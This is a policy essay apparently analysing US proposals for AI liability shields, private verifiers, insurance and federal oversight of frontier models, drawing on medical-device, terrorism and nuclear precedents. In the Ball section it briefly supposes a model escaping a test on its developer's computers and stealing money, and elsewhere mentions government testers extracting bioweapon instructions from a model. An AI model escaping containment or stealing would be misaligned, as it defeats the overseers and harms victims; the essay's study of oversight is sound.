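*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker wire that failed, after which Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the wire after finding it "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. Such reviews averaged 20 hours, and the agency had told Medtronic not to treat the result as an endorsement of the wire's safety. The Supreme Court let Lohr's lawsuit go ahead. All nine justices agreed that she could challenge the design, because the FDA had compared the wire with older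 products and had not decided whether it was safe.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on the label. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, which requires the FDA to find "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. These reviews took an average of 1,200 hours. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Riegel's claims were barred. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law gives them a claim for the violation.

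The two rulings are a good standard for judging SB 3444, although the Court was interpreting one statute and a legislature is free to grant a shield with no safety review. The bill's exemption for a model not materially different from an earlier one closely resembles the review in *Lohr*. But in that case the FDA made the comparison and Medtronic got no protection from the lawsuit, whereas under SB 3444 the developer would make the comparison itself and get the shield.

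CAISI may have enough staff time for a proper review. It might be able to spend one and a half person-years, or about 3,000 hours, on each frontier model, more than twice what the FDA spent on an average premarket approval. But unlike the FDA, CAISI has no duty to decide whether a product is safe and no power to keep it off the market.

*Riegel* also suggests a way around the vagueness of "reasonable assurance". The FDA had already applied that standard when it approved the catheter, so the Court didn't have to. The approval fixed the design, the manufacturing process and the label, and the manufacturer could not make changes affecting safety without permission. In a later lawsuit, a judge only has to compare the device with its approval. An AI agency could approve a model in the same way, but it would have to list which later changes to the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use would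 need new approval.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, argued that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients from dangerous devices, and would have said so clearly if it had meant to take away their right to sue. By the same reasoning, a legislature that wants an agency's approval of an AI system to replace lawsuits should say so in the statute and specify which claims survive.

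### The SAFETY Act and an office that reviews products for a shield

The SAFETY Act is closer to what AI developers might ask for, because a company can sell its product without government approval and applies only if it wants the shield. Congress passed it in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because companies feared that one failure of an anti-terrorism product could bankrupt them.

A company applies to the Office of SAFETY Act Implementation in the Department of Homeland Security with a description of the product, evidence that it works, and details of the company's finances and insurance. Technical and economic experts review the application, and the office aims to decide within about four months of receiving a complete one.

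The department grants two main levels of protection. A *designation* limits the company's liability after a terrorist attack to an amount of insurance that the department sets and the company must carry. It also rules out punitive damages. A *certification* adds a defense that can defeat the claims altogether. Before certifying a product, the department must find that it will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. Victims can overcome the defense only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what the company told the department.

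The office has approved hundreds of products and services, from bomb detectors to security arrangements for sports stadiums. In 2015 it certified products from the cybersecurity company FireEye, so it has experience with software. Its record shows that a government office can review very different technologies one at a time without a detailed rule for each.

Nobody knows how well the shield works after an attack, because it applies only if the secretary of homeland security declares that an act of terrorism has occurred. The closest test came after a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a music festival in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, sued more than a thousand victims in 2018 to establish that it owed them nothing, relying on the SAFETY Act certification of the festival's security contractor. The secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and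 MGM settled for $800 million before any court decided whether the act protected it.

Frontier models would fit the SAFETY Act poorly. The Department of Homeland Security considers, among other factors, whether a product would probably stay off the market without liability protection, and developers have been releasing frontier models for years without that protection. The act also covers products meant to prevent or limit harm from terrorism, so withholding them leaves the public less safe, whereas a frontier model can help terrorists as well as defenders.

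A designation usually lasts at least five years, which suits a product that changes slowly, such as a bomb detector. But if a developer replaced its AI model every three months, the office would still be reviewing the old model when the new one came out.

### Bills that would make developers pay more

Other proposals would increase developers' liability without offering a shield, and they have some support from an administration that otherwise dislikes AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). If lawsuits are to replace regulation, a liability shield would remove the main safeguard the administration still favors.

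But existing law may be too uncertain to do that job. Few precedents address who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be. An agent's behavior depends on both the company that built it and the customer who instructed it, and each can blame the other.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That matters for people harmed by a stranger's AI agent, who have no contract with the developer and may never have used its product. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking,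 Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is more detailed. It would let people sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care in designing an AI system or warning about its risks, or for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been. In a design case, they would normally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative that reduced the risk. The Supreme Court ruled out such design claims for vaccines in *Bruesewitz*.

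Under the bill, if an AI system violates a safety rule, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. If the system complies, the court may take that into account but can still find it defective. A weak regulator therefore does less damage than it would under a liability bargain, because a developer that satisfied a poor rule could still lose before a jury.

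The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including whether a person could realistically have stopped it and whether the developer tested it properly before release. As in the AI LEAD Act, following the regulations would not by itself defeat a lawsuit.

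The bill would also make developers keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after a model's release. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could assume those records would have hurt its case. This rule would partly substitute for inspection. In the Cutter incident, regulators didn't ask for the records of the batches that had failed. Under this bill, a developer that threw away records of failed tests would be taking a serious risk even if no official ever asked for them.

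The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, shares SB 3444's thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion in property damage. Above them, the ARCH Act would make the developer pay however careful it had been, while SB 3444 would excuse any developer that met its conditions and was not reckless. The ARCH Act also covers 500 serious injuries or illnesses, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It exempts businesses that only use or resell the model, so victims would not have to work out which company in a long chain was at fault.

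An important advantage of strict liability over negligence is that courts don't have to determine what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when experts disagree. Strict liability also gives even a careful developer a reason not to release a dangerous model.

It could also discourage useful work. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model for five years, even though it could not recall the copies. Some developers would probably stop publishing weights. The Future of Life Institute might welcome that, but researchers who rely on open models would be worse off. The vaccine lawsuits of the 1980s showed that companies may leave a market because of liability, even when their product does far more good than harm.

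The bill's largest gap is that it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. A company that could cause more harm than it could pay for would still skip some safety measures whose benefits to society exceed their cost. Someone would have to require those measures, and neither the ARCH Act nor the AI LEAD Act creates an agency that could.

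## Private verifiers and insurers in place of an agency

A legislature could leave most of an AI regulator's work to private organizations. Accounting firms already check companies' books, and insurers' engineers inspect reactors. Several proposals would have private verifiers or insurers decide which safety measures a developer needs, with a small government office overseeing them.

### Dean Ball's licensed verifiers

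Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, laid out a voluntary liability bargain of this kind:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private verifiers, which must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
2. A developer that wants protection chooses a verifier. The verifier publishes safety standards, certifies the developer and audits it once a year.
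3. A certified developer is immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each verifier and decides whether to renew its license.
5. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent gets no immunity.
6. A verifier can end the immunity of a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a negligent verifier, such as one that ignored a client's violations.

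Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write software that empties a thousand bank accounts. The victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if it had been at least grossly negligent. If the model had instead escaped from a test on the developer's computers and stolen the money itself, the developer would have no immunity.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. People who lose money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer whose product can be used for almost anything should not be liable for everything its customers do. This argument is reasonable for everyday fraud but weaker for biological weapons, because a model might give its user expertise, which a telephone does not, and the developer can train the model to refuse.

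He prefers private verifiers to a single agency because they could compete on cost and try different methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor developers. Some could specialize, for example in models whose weights anyone can download. Verifiers would certify companies instead of individual models, so a certificate would not expire whenever a developer updated a model. The commission would have no broad power to make rules, so the safety conditions would be whatever each verifier published.

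Ball would also accept a narrower immunity that stopped at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. Such a cap makes more sense than Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect developers only when an accident was large enough.

### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

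The company in the earlier example gained $45 million by skipping a $50 million safety measure. A verifier that let it skip the measure would be worth up to $45 million more to the company than a strict one.

Ball's safeguard is a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a verifier's license, every developer that verifier certified loses immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose each client of a lenient verifier has a 1% chance of an accident, any accident leads to revocation, and revocation affects only later lawsuits. If the company is the only client, it will prefer a strict verifier only if its future immunity is worth more than $4.5 billion. If five such companies share the lenient verifier, the chance of revocation rises to almost 5%, and each will prefer a strict one if its future immunity is worth more than about $920 million.

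So the collective penalty discourages developers from flocking to a lax verifier if they believe the commission would use it. They might doubt it if one verifier had certified most of the industry, because revoking its license would punish careful developers for a rival's accident and leave all its clients looking for a new verifier at the same time. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem with its power to shut down reactors, which was too severe for most violations. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct.

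Experience with other private checkers is not encouraging. Credit rating agencies compete and have reputations to protect, but the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat points to a better arrangement. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that the assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less.

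An AI commission could copy this by assigning verifiers to developers. This would remove the competition for clients that Ball wants, but verifiers could still compete over methods if the commission gave more work to those that found more real problems.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a stronger version of this bargain. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow. The March 2025 version would have let the attorney general license private verifiers. If a verifier had certified an AI product, nobody could have won damages for injuries or property damage the product caused, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

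The defense went well beyond customer misuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts it in its cars anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Revoking the verifier's license afterward would not have helped the family, because the defense depended on certification at the time of the injury.

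The committee's staff also doubted that the attorney general could supervise the verifiers. The bill required the attorney general to license at least one verifier, forbade any changes to the verifier's plan and had the verifier audit its own independence. Fathom, which helped write the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to be verifiers, so there might have been little competition.

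McNerney agreed to reduce the immunity to a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption too, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 therefore provides for licensed verifiers without a liability bargain. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to select and regulate these independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks.

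Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From 2029, only state-registered auditors may carry out the AI audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make the largest developers hire verifiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the CLAIM Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

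The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the smaller ones.

| Developer | Who is included | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new frontier model |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
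| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The bill lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Ball estimated that AI algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient a year. At that rate, a model requiring 10^26 operations today could be matched next year with a fifth as many. A developer could then build a more dangerous model that fell outside the law, and officials could not lower the thresholds to cover it.

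Like an ordinary auditor, the IVO would check whether a developer followed its safety framework, but it would also judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another week to judge the answer. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

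The bill's safety standard is weak, however. A developer meets it if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, where the expected loss was $1 billion, a model worth $5 billion to society would pass without the $50 million measure that would halve the risk. A good rule would require each additional precaution that was worth its cost. Commerce could partly fix this in its minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

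### How Commerce would license and discipline IVOs

The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security to license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

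An IVO would lose its license if it misled the government, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It could also lose the license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of.

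The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after Commerce first licensed one that had room for a client. If Commerce found no suitable applicant, or never acted on an application, the duty would never begin.

### What the fines would deter

A very large developer that failed to hire an IVO, blocked its access or withheld the required reports could owe up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation.

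The fine needed in the earlier example ranged from $45 million, if inspectors were certain to catch the breach, to $450 million, if they caught one breach in ten. A fine of $1 million a day would exceed those amounts only if the violation lasted more than 45 days in the first case or 450 in the second. It could therefore deter a long violation that an IVO was likely to notice, but a developer that locked its IVO out for the week before a launch would risk only $7 million.

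A bigger problem is that the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer could be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but it could refuse a measure the IVO recommended that was not in the framework and report the refusal honestly. The under secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill does not list breaking those rules among the offenses that carry the fine. The IVO's report could still embarrass the developer, help victims in court or prompt the government to intervene.

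### The power to suspend a model

The strongest sanction is an emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

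This is a power to block, not a licensing power, but it is still much better than the private letter that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline in June 2026. The developer could see the evidence and get a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

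However, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional questions. An eighteen-day shutdown like Anthropic's would probably still end before a court considered it.

### A liability shield for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act contains no liability shield for developers, but it would bar states from imposing new duties on them over disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this provision targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still apply laws that do not single out AI developers, so ordinary negligence suits should remain possible.

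The bill does shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected as a matter of law.

Some protection is reasonable, because an organization with a few dozen employees could not pay for a $100 billion disaster, and few would take the job if they might have to. But an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model would risk only its license and reputation. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a sum it could insure, or require it to post a bond that it would lose if it had been negligent. Either would give the IVO a reason to take care without threatening to bankrupt it over a single mistake.

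### METR and the other assessors inside AI companies

Some developers have already given private assessors inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees', and it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

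OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are generous for a voluntary arrangement, and the assessors can learn things that no outsider could. But bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings. The developer's right to redact also limits what METR can publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report showed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could see the full report and decide whether the developer had cut too much from the public version.

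Paying for investigations is another difficulty. METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, in its inquiry into a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for them, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An assessor that needs a developer's help to afford an investigation is not fully independent of that developer, though this doesn't mean that METR went easy on anyone. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Pooled funding would work much like the common fund in Gujarat.

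### Nuclear insurers and the industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power has had private overseers for decades. The insurance pool that began in the 1950s is now called American Nuclear Insurers, and it sells $500 million of liability coverage for each reactor site. Its engineers inspect the plants, and an owner's premium depends partly on what they find.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The liability insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the cleanup cost around $1 billion. Other utilities feared that another accident at any plant could end the industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

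INPO's teams, which include experts on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the utilities' chief executives but does not publish them. A poor grade is embarrassing and can also raise what the owner pays to insure the plant itself.

Even so, INPO needed help from a government agency with the power to close plants. For years INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO took its criticism to the board.

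AI developers would find this kind of cooperation harder. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing other utilities how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and sharing information could get them into trouble under antitrust law. They also have less to lose from an accident, because a model still works after it has helped someone make a virus, while a meltdown destroys the owner's reactor.

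### Insurance for AI catastrophes

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher who has studied nuclear insurance, proposes applying parts of the nuclear system to AI. Frontier developers would be liable for catastrophes however careful they were, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have reason to study how accidents might happen, monitor developers and advise them on prevention. They might also lobby for stricter regulation, as the nuclear insurers did in the 1950s. Trout does not regard insurance as a replacement for regulation.

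Private insurers could cover only a small part of the worst losses. For the rest, Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity, with a fee that depends on the risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk, and the system would reward honest estimates.

In the worked example, the company's liability is capped at $1 billion, so the government would cover the other $99 billion of an accident. A fee equal to the government's expected loss would be $990 million at a 1% risk and $495 million at 0.5%. By cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the $50 million safety measure would save the company $495 million in fees and $5 million in expected liability, which together equal the measure's full value to society. Under a flat fee like the one in the 1957 nuclear act, the company would save only the $5 million in expected liability.

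Another proposal, shared residual liability, would make frontier developers cover any damages that one of them could not pay. In the example without a cap, a company with $20 billion would leave $80 billion unpaid, and four equally rich rivals would owe $20 billion each. The safety measure would then be worth $100 million to each of the five companies. Together they would gain from it even if it cost $200 million, which was too much for the first company alone.

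The rivals would need the power to make the company adopt the measure, however, because its own incentive would not change. They might set up an inspection body like INPO, with the right to expel a careless member or charge it more. But the strongest developers could use that right against a smaller competitor, so the government would have to supervise this body too.

Both proposals work only if someone can estimate the risk. Car insurers can do this from millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If five developers went four years without one, that would be twenty developer-years of experience, and each developer's true risk could still be as high as about 15% a year. An insurer could not use this record to tell a company with a 1% annual risk from one with a 0.5% risk, so it could not offer a discount for the safety measure.

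Nuclear insurers faced the same lack of data in 1957. They limited their coverage and relied on engineers and government licensing rules. AI insurers could rely on model tests, but an AI flaw can affect every customer at once, so selling more policies would not spread the risk the way it does for house fires. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Insurance is more promising for common, smaller losses, such as an AI agent making a bad payment, because insurers will soon have many claims to learn from.

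### What the government would still have to know

Licensing verifiers would take fewer officials than testing every model, but almost as much expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's tests could detect a catastrophic risk, when those tests had become obsolete, and whether an IVO or a developer was to blame for a failure. An official who could not test a frontier model would have trouble making any of these decisions.

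California will face the same difficulty. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the cost of designating verifiers as unknown but potentially significant. A later version of the bill assigned standard-setting to a seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law relies on a state agency and working groups. Industry groups also told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, so the state cannot simply license existing auditors.

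A small government team could still do a lot. Two or three people could repeat METR's study of Anthropic once a year at each of five developers. Officials could also test verifiers by giving each applicant a model in which government researchers had hidden a dangerous flaw. Unlike a verifier's popularity with developers, this test would show whether it could find problems, though only the kinds the researchers had thought of.

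The government would need its own experts most in an emergency. If an IVO reported that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer would probably dispute it, and the secretary might have only hours to decide. Shutting the model down could cost the developer billions of dollars, but people could die if the secretary waited. Without staff who already knew the model and had access to it, the secretary would have to take the word of either the verifier or the developer.

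## Proposals to build an AI regulator before or alongside a shield

Congress could give the government its own experts and legal powers either before it protects any AI developer from lawsuits or in the same law. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight in June 2026, and members of Congress have written several bills, but none of these proposals has become law. They differ most in whether officials could stop a release and in what would happen if a safety test ran late.

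### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2 would make CAISI a permanent agency with its own statute, fast hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before release. CAISI could recommend safety measures but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

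Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. According to a Fudan University summary, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants AI regulation modeled on aviation safety. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see its unredacted risk reports and publish a review of them.

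Under Anthropic's main option for enforcement, a government agency could act against a developer on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

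The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that legislators could start with something lighter.

The agency could block a release, but a developer would not need its approval before each one. Anthropic also lists optional limits on the agency, one of which would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose government testers got instructions for a biological weapon out of a model that a private evaluator had judged safe. If the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access, the agency could do nothing. This limit would protect developers from a hostile administration, but it would waste the government's expertise when the public most needed it.

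A better option in Anthropic's framework would require the agency to go to court for any penalty or ban. In an emergency, the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Two days after the framework was published, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market with a private letter, which gave the company good reason to want such a rule.

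### What happens when a test is late

Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the plan, objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test each model, needs the full 30 days, and can test two models at a time. If five developers submit models on the same day, three of them can release theirs without a finished test. A developer with a worrying model would therefore have a reason to submit it when CAISI was busy.

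OpenAI reasonably wants a deadline, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a useful product indefinitely, and officials could punish a company by working slowly. But Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The review period should also start only when CAISI has everything it needs, or a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly.

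The blueprint does put some pressure on a developer whose test is late. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only after it had gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so the developer would presumably have no federal customers for it until CAISI finished. That would matter little to a company that sells mostly to the public.

Anthropic's plan treats a missing evaluation as a violation, so the agency could block a developer's next models until an evaluator had completed it. Developers would have a reason to start early, but a careful one might still be punished because there were too few qualified evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature profession of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. The evaluator would review the developer's risk reports, which come out every six months, so a new model could still reach the public between reviews.

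### The bills in Congress

Neither company said how much its plan would cost. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. That is ten times what Congress now appropriates. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to be the main costs, because testing a model is cheap compared with training one.

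The draft would also write CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would make the center harder to abolish, but the director would need further protection to contradict the secretary safely. For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned to the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers. The House referred it to two committees.

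Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers would have to submit safety data to a federal evaluation program and could not deploy a high-risk model without complying, according to CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. The department runs laboratories that once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so it has the classified computers and weapons scientists that CAISI lacks. But a developer could submit all its safety data and still have a dangerous model. The energy secretary would report to Congress every year and recommend further oversight, so the bill is partly a way to find out what a permanent regulator should do. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according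 to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would make developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July to require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment, with voluntary reporting of safety incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). By late September he had a stricter bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release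 and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Power over a release | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None | The developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency could block a developer's next models after a violation | A missing evaluation is a violation |
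| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | A developer that doesn't comply cannot deploy | The developer must comply before deployment |
| Warner's September bill | AI Safety Board | The board would set enforceable standards | The board gets access at least 45 days before release |

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". If he meant courts, Anthropic's proposal to require the agency to sue would partly meet his objection. Cruz also insisted that any federal standards deal with the growing number of state AI laws.

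Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In early September, people involved thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Their draft combined this duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

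A power to block would fill the biggest gap in American law on frontier models. But "reasonable steps" is as vague as the negligence standard, so the Commerce Department would have to turn it into requirements an inspector could check.

By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said committee work on the bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner said he would keep pushing his own bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027.

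### The problem of order

Congress can preempt a state law with one sentence in a statute, but building a regulator takes years because somebody has to hire the staff, work out the tests, define the terms and find qualified auditors. Khan warns that if Congress preempts state laws first, it could block ones that work before the federal system can replace them.

Definitions alone can take a long time. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Khan notes that four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Definitions for AI are harder in some respects because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure AI-accelerated research. CAISI can hardly avoid consulting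 them, because they employ most of the experts, but Khan thinks the agency should publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decisions itself.

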